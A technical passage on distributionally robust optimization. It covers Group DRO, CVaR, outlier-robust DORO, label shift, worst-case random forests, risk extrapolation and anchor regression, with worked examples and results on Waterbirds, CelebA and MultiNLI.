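|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |
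| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Chi-squared ball | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |

Adding contamination improved both accuracies over plain Group DRO. Restricting the training data to the bulk set without adding contamination did not, so filtering alone does not explain the gain. Random guessing would get about half of every group right, so 51.6% is useful only for comparing training methods. CVaR and the chi-squared ball raised the worst-group accuracy from 2% to above 20% without group labels, but remained far behind the methods that used them.

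### Unseen points

Reweighting leaves zero probabilities at zero, so it cannot add children to the data of a hospital that has never treated any. This limit applies to trimming and to KL and chi-squared balls of any radius. Contamination within a bulk set can put probability on unseen points in that set, and Wasserstein balls can move probability to new points. But Duchi and Namkoong argue that Wasserstein balls make computation harder and require more restrictive assumptions about the loss.

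Reweighting may still help outside its guarantee. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong trained models to predict quality ratings for 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines, which are not a subgroup of red ones. Marginal DRO had lower error than ERM and ordinary DRO on the white wines as a whole and on their worst subgroups. The theory doesn't explain this, and a single pair of wine types is weak evidence about other shifts.

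### Classification errors

Many classifiers are judged by their error rate, which is the average of a loss equal to 1 for each error and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 20% of the data. A trimming set with $\alpha\le0.2$ can put all its weight on the errors, so the worst-case loss is 1. The same is true of every classifier with an error rate of at least 20%, wherever its errors fall. In general, Zhai and colleagues show that

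$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\ \text{error rate}/\alpha\},$$

so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the corresponding result for $f$-divergence balls. All errors have the same loss, so the worst case depends only on how many there are.

In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which distinguishes a near miss from a confident error. Hu and colleagues prove that, for models with a single numerical output, the result of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. They conclude that in classification this mostly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Their argument is weaker for regression, where the same loss is used for training and testing. The CivilComments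 results also show that DRO with a smooth loss can change which groups a simple classifier gets wrong, even though this change alone does not lower the worst-case error rate over all reweightings.

One remedy is to restrict the shift. Hu and colleagues do this with structural assumptions. Letting the weights depend only on chosen attributes, such as age and region, has a similar effect. The average loss for a given age and region can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so where the errors fall matters again. Letting the weights depend on the full input $x$ may not restrict them enough. If each input has only one correct answer, a fixed classifier is either right or wrong on it, and the original problem returns unless the method also pools the losses of nearby inputs.

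Zhai and colleagues instead randomise the classifier. For example, suppose five classifiers each have 90% accuracy, and at least four are right on every example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10% of examples. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has an error probability above 0.2, so the CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average accuracy stays at 90%. The errors are now spread over half of the examples instead of a tenth. On four data sets, ensembles trained this way had lower CVaR than ERM for small $\alpha$. With 30 classifiers, training took three to six times as long as ERM. Random decisions can also be exploited, since a rejected credit applicant could keep applying until the system picked a favourable classifier.

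### Outliers

A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, so the worst-case distribution in every set in the table gives it extra weight. In the five-point example, raising the largest loss by 1 raises the mean by 0.2, but it raises the worst-case expected loss by 0.33 under trimming, 0.52 under contamination and 0.6 under total variation.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor results on COMPAS. With the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM performed only slightly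 worse, while DRO again became inaccurate and unstable. The label-flipping experiment is more convincing because, as *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges, not all the removed examples were outliers.

Their method, DORO, discards a fraction of the highest losses at each training step and takes the worst case over the rest. It made DRO more accurate and more stable on COMPAS and on larger image and comment datasets. In the five-point example, discarding the loss of 0.8 and trimming the other four points to their worst 60% lowers the worst case from 0.567 to 0.408, close to the ordinary mean. This is right if the discarded point was a mistake, but if it represented a small group that the model serves badly, DORO has removed the case that DRO was supposed to protect. The modeller can't tell which it was from the size of the loss. DORO also gives up a computational advantage of convex sets. It takes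 the smallest worst case over all ways of discarding data, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex, so training can have poor local minima even when the loss is convex.

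## Changes in the proportions of known subgroups

The reweighting sets of the previous section give every data point its own weight, so mislabelled examples can dominate them. If the modeller knows each data point's subgroup, all members of a subgroup can share one weight, so only the proportions of the subgroups change.

Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the distributions of $K$ groups and $\alpha_k$ the share of group $k$ in the training data, so that $P=\sum_k\alpha_kP_k$. The set of all mixtures of the groups is

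$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^K q_kP_k:\ q_k\ge0,\ \sum_k q_k=1\Big\}.$$

The set of all mixtures of $K$ known group distributions is a polytope whose vertices are those distributions, apart from any that are already mixtures of the others. It has at most $K-1$ dimensions, however many data points or variables there are. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) describes it as wider than the usual divergence ball but with fewer degrees of freedom. A group that supplies 1% of the training data can become the whole population, which multiplies the weight of its members by 100. A trimming set that permits this must have $\alpha=0.01$, so it also contains the distribution concentrated on the hardest 1% of the data, whatever groups those cases come from.

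By the hull theorem, the worst-case risk over the whole polytope is the largest group loss, $\max_k L_k(\theta)$, and Group DRO minimises this maximum.

The size of the set depends on how the modeller defines the groups. If the modeller splits a group in two, the old group is a mixture of the new ones, so the new polytope contains the old one and the worst-case risk can't fall. If every data point is its own group, the worst-case risk is the largest loss in the sample.

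### What bounds on the proportions add

The largest group loss ignores every group except the worst. A model with losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 at three hospitals has the same worst-case risk as a model with a loss of 0.9 at all three, although it is plainly better. A lower limit on the shares removes this tie. Suppose that every group keeps a share of at least $c$, where $c\le 1/K$. The worst case gives each group its minimum and the whole remainder to the group with the highest loss:

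$$\max_{q_k\ge c,\;\sum_k q_k=1}\;\sum_k q_kL_k=(1-Kc)\max_kL_k+c\sum_kL_k.$$

With $c=0.1$, the two models have worst-case risks of 0.79 and 0.90.

The lower limit on each group's proportion can also be a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its training share. The worst-case loss is then $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest group loss. This is Huber contamination with groups in place of data points, and it gives ERM at $\varepsilon=0$ and Group DRO at $\varepsilon=1$.

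If the groups also have upper limits, one starts with every group at its lower limit and assigns the remaining probability from highest loss to lowest, filling each group to its upper limit before moving to the next. Suppose the three hospitals supply 20%, 30% and 50% of the training data, and each share can change by at most 10 percentage points. The lower limits add up to 70%. Of the remaining 30%, the hospital with loss 0.9 receives 20 points and the one with loss 0.5 receives 10. The worst mixture is 30%, 30% and 40%, with an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.43 on the training mixture and 0.90 over the whole polytope.

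Such limits need evidence about the future population. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) includes a limit on the change in proportions in its general formula but omits it in the experiments, because research on spurious correlations usually assumes no reliable knowledge of the new proportions. A hospital with ten years of admission records has more evidence than that, so the full polytope would probably be too cautious for it.

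### Label shift

Under label shift, the frequency of each class $y$ changes, but the distribution of inputs $x$ within each class stays the same. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes this as a change from $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ to $p(x\mid y)\,q(y)$. If each class is a group, label shift is a change in the group proportions, which are the class frequencies. The assumption is most plausible when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more patients have influenza, but influenza still produces much the same symptoms.

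Suppose that a diagnostic score has distribution $N(0,1)$ in healthy patients and $N(2,1)$ in sick ones, and that 10% of the training patients are sick. A classifier labels a patient as sick when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Its error rate is linear in the share of sick patients, so the worst case lies at an end of the range permitted for that share.

| Threshold | Best when the set allows | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients misdiagnosed | Error at 10% sick | Worst error, 5–30% sick | Worst error, any share |
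|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | only 10% sick (ERM) | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 17.4% | 53.9% |
| 1.42 | 5–30% sick | 28.2% | 7.7% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 28.2% |
| 1.00 | any share | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

ERM misses more than half of the sick patients because they are rare in training. DRO over the full polytope equalises the two kinds of error, but this more than doubles the error rate on the training mixture. If the hospital learns the new share of sick patients before it uses the model, it can set the best threshold for that share directly and doesn't need DRO.

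Groups can also be defined by both the answer and another attribute, such as a photograph's background. Changing their proportions then changes the association between the attribute and the answer, so the polytope includes populations in which a shortcut learned from the training data stops working.

### The Group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm is a version of the alternating method described earlier that uses one training example at a time. It starts with some initial weights, for example $q_k=1/K$, and repeats four steps:

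1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw a training example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell(\theta;x,y)}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a weighted gradient step on the model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

Because every group is equally likely to be chosen, the average model step is proportional to $\sum_kq_k\nabla L_k(\theta)$, as in the general method.

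An earlier algorithm selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual update is more stable and has a convergence guarantee for convex losses. It adds less than 5% to the running time of stochastic gradient descent. Training requires group labels, but the finished model can make predictions without them.

### The founding experiments

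Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO in 2019 on three classification tasks in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the answer:

- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images are waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts whether their hair is blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images are of blond men.
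- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a sentence that does follow.

Each combination of answer and attribute formed a group, giving four groups for each image task and six for the text task. The researchers adapted a pretrained ResNet50 to each image task and a pretrained BERT to the text task. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

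| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, Group DRO gave no real improvement on CelebA or MultiNLI. The networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, leaving almost no loss for the group weights to act on. The groups differed only on new data, where the networks did much worse on the small ones. Sagawa and colleagues describe the standard results as a failure of both methods, although Group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds even then.

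Stronger regularisation prevented the networks from fitting all the training data, and the choice of objective then mattered. ERM maintained high average accuracy at the expense of the rare groups, whereas Group DRO had similar accuracy across groups. On CelebA, for example, training accuracy on the worst group under the strong penalty was 40.4% with ERM and 93.4% with Group DRO. Average test accuracy was usually 1 to 3 points lower with Group DRO. The strong penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping produced a gain.

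Even a regularised network can overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 images and 0.04 to that of a group with 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

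A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often and minimise the average loss. The researchers compared this upweighting with the other methods after searching a wider range of training settings.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the image tasks, so adaptive weights improved results only modestly there. They helped more on MultiNLI, where equal weights overemphasised the rare group and reduced performance on the others.

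### Later results on the same tasks

Group DRO remains hard to beat on these image tasks. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. A method that starts from a small group-balanced set and expands it in stages reached 90.3% and 91.0%. Retraining only the last layer of a network gave 90.2% on Waterbirds, and its average accuracy was higher than Group DRO's (97.0% against 92.7%), which suggests that ordinary training had already produced the features needed to recognise the birds. On CelebA, last-layer retraining reached only 80.7%.

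Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds came from three landbird species that were mislabelled as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 94.1%. Small differences between methods on the original version are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Worst-case random forests

Freni and colleagues applied the same objective to regression with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their preferred method grows the trees as usual and keeps the regions, but replaces the constants with ones that minimise the largest mean squared error in any group. Each group's error is a convex quadratic function of the constants, so standard solvers can find the best values for a given tree.

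One simulation had a single input and three groups that differed in their inputs and in how the answer depended on the input. The researchers could calculate exactly which curve had the lowest worst-case risk, and the worst-case forest came closest to it. They report the mean integrated squared error, which is the squared gap between a fitted curve and its target, summed over the range of inputs and averaged over 100 runs.

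| Method | Mean integrated squared error |
|---|---|
| Worst-case random forest | 2.25 |
| Weighted combination of separate forests for each group | 4.48 |
| Ordinary random forest | 6.97 |
| Neural network trained with Group DRO | 11.88 |

The worst-case forest and the network both minimise the largest group error, so the uncertainty set can't explain the difference between them, which must come from the network or how it was trained. The comparison did not include a network trained with ERM, so it doesn't show whether Group DRO helped or harmed the network.

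Another of their simulations has three groups. In each, the average answer follows one slope for negative inputs and another for positive inputs. The pairs of slopes are (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). All groups have the same inputs and the same noise, so for a model of this form, a group's mean squared error grows with the squared distance between the model's pair of slopes and the group's. The model with the lowest worst-case risk is therefore the centre of the smallest circle that contains all three points. This is (1.25, 2.25), halfway between the first two groups. The third group lies inside the circle, so it doesn't affect the result. ERM instead gives the average of the three points, about (1.67, 1.83).

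The largest group error was 24.9 for the ordinary forest and 16.8 for the worst-case forest, while the average error was slightly higher for the worst-case forest, at 13.7 compared with 12.8. In a separate test where all the groups had the same distribution, the worst-case forest performed about as well as the ordinary one.

Freni and colleagues also predicted house prices in the 25 largest Californian counties, training on 20 counties and testing on the other five. They did this for five geographical splits and recorded the largest error among the test counties in each. The worst-case forest had the lowest maximum error in four splits, and the ordinary forest had the lowest in the other. The Group DRO network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five. The worst-case forest also beat the ordinary forest in 126 of 200 random choices of test counties. The advantage is useful but moderate,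 and the hull theorem doesn't guarantee it, since a new county need not be a mixture of the training counties.

### Groups with different amounts of noise

The smallest-circle picture requires all groups to have equal noise variance. In general, the mean squared error in group $k$ is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the group's average answers, plus the group's noise variance $\sigma_k^2$. A noisy group can therefore have the highest loss under every reasonable model, and Group DRO then fits that group alone.

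Suppose the answers in one group are always 0, while the answers in another have mean 1 and variance 2. For a single prediction $\theta$, the expected squared losses are $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2+2$, respectively. The noisy group has the higher loss for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so Group DRO chooses $\theta=1$. This gives the group without noise a loss of 1, which $\theta=0$ would avoid.

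Regret removes the effect of noise by subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss from its loss. The lowest attainable losses here are 0 and 2, so the regrets are $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, and $\theta=0.5$ minimises the larger one. Freni and colleagues show that when the model class contains each group's true conditional mean, the solution that minimises worst-case regret does not depend on the noise variances. In their forests, using regret only subtracts a constant from each group's error, so the problem stays convex.

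The modeller still has to estimate the lowest attainable loss, which is difficult for small groups. Regret may also be the wrong criterion if the cause of the noise can be fixed. For example, errors from one hospital's poor measuring equipment count as unavoidable under regret, though better equipment would reduce them.

### Changes inside a group

The polytope mixes fixed group distributions. If none of the blond men in the training photographs wears glasses, no mixture of the training groups contains a blond man with glasses. Jo and colleagues therefore let each group change as well as its share:

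$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_kq_kQ_k:\ q_k\ge0,\ \sum_kq_k=1,\ W_\infty(Q_k,P_k)\le\varepsilon_k\Big\}.$$

The distance $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that measures the farthest that any probability mass moves, rather than the average distance. The radius $\varepsilon_k=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_k}$ is larger for groups with fewer training examples, because fewer examples give a less reliable estimate of the group's distribution.

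Each ball around a group is convex, and this hierarchical set is the convex hull of their union, so it is convex too. By the hull theorem, the worst-case loss is the highest of the groups' losses, each taken at the worst distribution in that group's ball. The set is usually no longer a polytope, because a ball can have infinitely many extreme points.

Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features that feed the network's last layer. For each training example, the algorithm moves the features one gradient step in the direction that increases the loss and brings them back inside the permitted radius if necessary. It then applies the usual Group DRO updates using the moved features. The resulting objective is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, since some of the moved features may not correspond to any real image. The features also change as the network learns, so the uncertainty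 set changes during training and a given $\varepsilon$ does not correspond to a fixed amount of visible change in an image.

To test the method, they changed the smallest group between training and testing in three data sets. The first consists of handwritten digits whose colour is associated with the label.

| Data set | Change in the smallest group | Group DRO, original data | Group DRO, changed group | Hierarchical set, original data | Hierarchical set, changed group |
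|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright in training, rotated by 90° in testing | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | No glasses in training, glasses in testing | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The percentages are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs. The clearest result is on CelebA, where the hierarchical set scored 12 points higher than Group DRO but still 18 points lower than it did on the original data. On the digits, Group DRO's accuracy had a spread of 8.2 points, so the 6-point gap is uncertain. On Waterbirds, accuracy appears to improve under the change because the original data contains mislabelled species.

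*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* replaces the fixed radius of the Wasserstein ball around each group with a penalty on the distance that data points move. The paper tested this method on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data gave equal weight to all levels of education, while the test data kept the original proportions. Worst-group accuracy over ten runs was 8.2% for ERM, 2.9% for Wasserstein DRO without groups, 56.1% for Group DRO and 61.3% for the new method.

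Knowing the groups thus accounted for most of the improvement. The further gain of 5 points is less certain, because the new method's accuracy had a spread of 6 points. The method's penalty was only 0.0001, so the number of gradient steps probably limited how far the data moved more than the penalty did.

When the modeller has inputs from the new population but no answers for them, *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* fixes the distribution of inputs at the observed one and mixes only the groups' distributions of the answer given the input. The resulting set is also a polytope with at most $K$ vertices. In a simulation with two groups, the method had a lower worst-case risk over this set than Group DRO and ERM, as expected, since it is the only one of the three that minimises that risk.

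### Missing group labels

Michel objects that specifying the groups for Group DRO in advance takes considerable expertise. Even when the modeller knows which groups matter, the data may not record who belongs to them. CVaR covers every sufficiently large subgroup without labels but can be too conservative, so another approach is to estimate the groups.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (October 2026) applied this idea to TabPFN, a pretrained network for data in tables. TabPFN predicts the answer for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows and giving more weight to the relevant ones. The researchers clustered the network's internal representations of the training rows separately within each class and used the clusters as groups for Group DRO. They then trained only a small component, with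 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the network), that adjusts the weights on the labelled rows.

On five data sets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. The best earlier method without group labels reached 62.9% worst-group accuracy. Retraining the whole network to minimise average loss gave 48.0%, whereas retraining it with Group DRO gave 69.0%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

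The gains were smaller on a separate set of income data from three American states. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% when training and test data came from the same state, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the estimated clusters, so it extends to the true groups only if they are mixtures of those clusters. A true group that occupies only the hardest part of a cluster may have a much higher loss than the cluster as a whole.

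### Risk extrapolation

Every mixture in the subgroup polytope lies between the training groups. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, expect future populations to differ in the same directions as the training groups but perhaps by more. They therefore allow the lower limit $c$ on the weights to be negative. The earlier formula still holds, and for negative $c$ it becomes

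$$\max_kL_k+|c|\sum_j\Big(\max_kL_k-L_j\Big).$$

The objective is thus the largest group loss plus a penalty on the gaps between the groups' losses. The allowed weights still form a polytope with $K$ vertices. At each vertex, one group has weight $1+(K-1)|c|$ and the others have weight $-|c|$.

Suppose a picture's colour matches its label in 80% of one group and 90% of another. Ordinary mixtures cover only matching rates from 80% to 90%. Weights of 8 and −7 give a rate of $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$, or 10%, so risk extrapolation can cover a population in which the association is reversed. But weights of 10 and −9 would give a rate of −10%, which is impossible. Krueger and colleagues call such a combination a quasiprobability distribution, because its total is 1 but some of its probabilities may be negative.

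If the groups have no data points in common, as in Waterbirds, any negative weight produces negative probabilities. The worst-case loss can then also take an impossible value. For example, if the three hospitals' losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 are error rates, a limit of $c=-0.5$ gives a worst-case "error rate" of 1.45, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. In such cases the objective is better understood as a penalty on unequal losses than as protection against a possible population.

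Negative weights also make training harder. A weighted sum of convex losses is convex if the weights are non-negative, but may not be if some are negative. For example, losses of $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-1)^2$ with weights 2 and −1 give $-2\theta^2+8\theta-4$, which is concave. The worst weights are still easy to find for a fixed model, but the objective for training the model may have poor local minima. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues in practice replaced the maximum with a smoother objective, the sum of the group losses plus a multiple of their variance.

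They tested this version on coloured digits. Colour predicted the answer better than shape in the training groups, but its association with the answer was reversed in the test data. As the variance penalty increased, the network relied less on colour and its losses became more equal across the training groups. A moderate penalty gave the lowest worst-case loss on those groups, so Group DRO would have selected the network trained with it. A stronger penalty raised the training losses but made performance more consistent across colour associations.

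Equalising losses is a poor aim when the groups differ in noise. In the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2+2$, Group DRO gives $\theta=1$, with losses of 1 and 2. With any limit $c$ of −0.5 or lower, risk extrapolation gives $\theta=1.5$, where both losses are 2.25 and both groups are worse off than under Group DRO.

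## Translations and other movements of the inputs

No mixture of known groups contains an input that the groups themselves lack. But if a hospital's scale starts to read half a kilogram too high, many of the recorded weights may be new to the model. A modeller can describe such a change by moving the inputs, and can allow three kinds of movement:

- A common translation adds the same vector $\delta$ to every input, as the faulty scale does.
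- A random translation adds a vector drawn independently of the data point, as an unsteady measuring device does.
- A separate movement shifts each input by its own amount, which may depend on the input and its label. A spammer who rewrites each message to get past a filter causes this kind of shift.

Suppose that no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The set of common translations, which move every input by the same vector, then has parameter convexity but usually not mixture convexity, like the normal family $N(\delta,1)$. Random translations are mixtures of common ones, so by the hull theorem both sets have the same worst-case risk. Separate movements, which can differ between inputs, include both kinds of translation and can lead to a higher worst-case risk.

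### One translation for all inputs, or one for each

Let a linear model predict the single number $\beta^\top x$, and let the loss be convex in the prediction. As with squared error earlier, a common translation affects the expected loss only through $\beta^\top\delta$, and the worst case lies at an end of that number's range. If $\delta$ may have any length up to $\varepsilon$ in some norm, the range runs from $-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the largest value of $\beta^\top\delta$ over translations of length 1. Therefore

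$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}[\ell(\beta^\top X+\beta^\top\delta,Y)]=\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[\ell(\beta^\top X+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*,Y)],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\beta^\top X-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*,Y)]\big\}.$$

Two evaluations are enough, however many features the model has. For example, if each of 1,000 features may shift by up to $\varepsilon$, the set of translations is a box with $2^{1000}$ vertices, but its dual norm is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$. For any other polytope of translations, two linear programmes find the largest and smallest values of $\beta^\top\delta$. The shortcut fails for models with several outputs, which are the NP-hard case described earlier.

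A linear model is also easy to handle when the points move separately. Each point has its own worst end of the range, so the worst-case risk is an average of $n$ maxima instead of the maximum of two averages.

A dataset has two points, $x=1$ with label 1 and $x=-1$ with label $-1$. The model's score is $x$, and the hinge loss for label $y$, $\max(0,1-yx)$, is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so both points start with zero loss. Translating both points by 0.5 to the right moves the point at $-1$ to $-0.5$, where its loss is 0.5, and the other to 1.5, where its loss is still zero. The worst average loss for a common translation of at most 0.5 is therefore 0.25. If the points can move separately, each can move 0.5 towards the other, and the average loss is 0.5. A modeller who expects a miscalibrated instrument to shift all inputs equally, but trains against separate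 movements, therefore guards against twice the loss that the instrument could cause.

### Random translations with a bounded second moment

A strict limit on the length of every translation is hard to justify if large errors occur occasionally. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, bound the average squared size of the translation instead. In their model the answer responds to the shift:

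$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta^{*\top}X+\xi.$$

The random translation $A$ has a different distribution in each environment, such as a hospital or an experiment. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have mean zero, are independent of $A$, and have the same joint distribution in every environment. They may be correlated, for instance because an unmeasured variable affects both the inputs and the answer. If they are, the coefficients that predict best on the training data differ from $\beta^*$.

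The uncertainty set contains every distribution that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\preceq M$, which means that the average of $(u^\top A)^2$ is at most $u^\top Mu$ for every direction $u$. The set has mixture convexity, as do other sets defined by bounds on raw moments.

To find the worst case, write the prediction error as $Y-\beta^\top X=(\beta^*-\beta)^\top(A+\eta)+\xi$ and take the average of its square. The products of $A$ with the noise average to zero, which leaves

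$$(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\big(\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]+\Sigma_\eta\big)(\beta^*-\beta)+2(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2,$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ its covariance with $\xi$, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance of $\xi$. The expression is linear in the second-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$, and it is largest when that matrix equals $M$. A normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $M$ attains this worst case. Minimising the resulting quadratic over $\beta$ gives the robust coefficients:

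$$\beta_{\text{rob}}=\beta^*+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}.$$

With a single input, $\beta^*=1$, noise variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the robust coefficient is $1+\frac{0.5}{M+1}$. It falls from 1.5 at $M=0$ to 1.1 at $M=4$ and tends to 1 as $M$ grows.

| Coefficient | Best when the set allows | Squared error without a shift | Worst squared error, $M=4$ | Worst squared error, $M=100$ |
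|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no shift (ERM) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 25.75 |
| 1.1 | second moment up to 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | shifts of any size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ERM uses the correlation between the noise terms to predict better, but this correlation gives no information about how the answer changes when the input shifts. The coefficient 1.1 loses most of that advantage, but its error is almost the same with and without shifts of the permitted size.

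These results depend on the answer changing with the input. The right dose of a drug may change if a patient gains weight, but not if the scale is wrong. For independent measurement errors with mean squares up to $\gamma$, *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst case adds $\gamma\sum_k\beta_k^2$ to the ordinary squared error. This is the penalty of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. On the training data of the example, measurement error with a mean square of 4 lowers the best coefficient from 1.5 to 0.3, compared with 1.1 for translations of the same size when the answer changes with the input. A norm or a matrix $M$ alone therefore does not determine which model is robust.

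### Anchor regression

The formula for $\beta_{\text{rob}}$ contains $\beta^*$, which the modeller doesn't know. But if the training data already contain shifts, they show how the answer responds to them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a recorded variable that influences the data without being influenced by it, such as the location, period or experimental batch. They call it an anchor. Their method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the rest. With $P_A$ for the projection that extracts the predictable part, anchor regression minimises

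$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top\beta)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top\beta)\big)^2\big].$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises errors that vary from one batch to another.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, this objective equals the worst-case risk over all fixed shifts $v$ with $vv^\top\preceq\gamma S$, where $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the shifts that the anchor caused in training. The allowed shifts form an ellipsoid, stretched in the directions in which the training data varied most. With $\gamma=5$, they can be $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ times as large as the typical training shift. Random shifts with second moment at most $\gamma S$ form a larger set, but the worst squared error is the same, because the error depends on the shifts only through their second moment. The objective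 can be minimised with a single least-squares regression, after multiplying the anchor-related part of the inputs and answers by $\sqrt\gamma$.

In one example, the anchor $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the answer: $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. At deployment, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. The best coefficient for a given $\gamma$ is $1+\frac{2}{2+\gamma}$.

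| $\gamma$ | Coefficient | Squared error, $t=0$ | Squared error, $t=1.8$ | Squared error, $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (remove the anchor's effect) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
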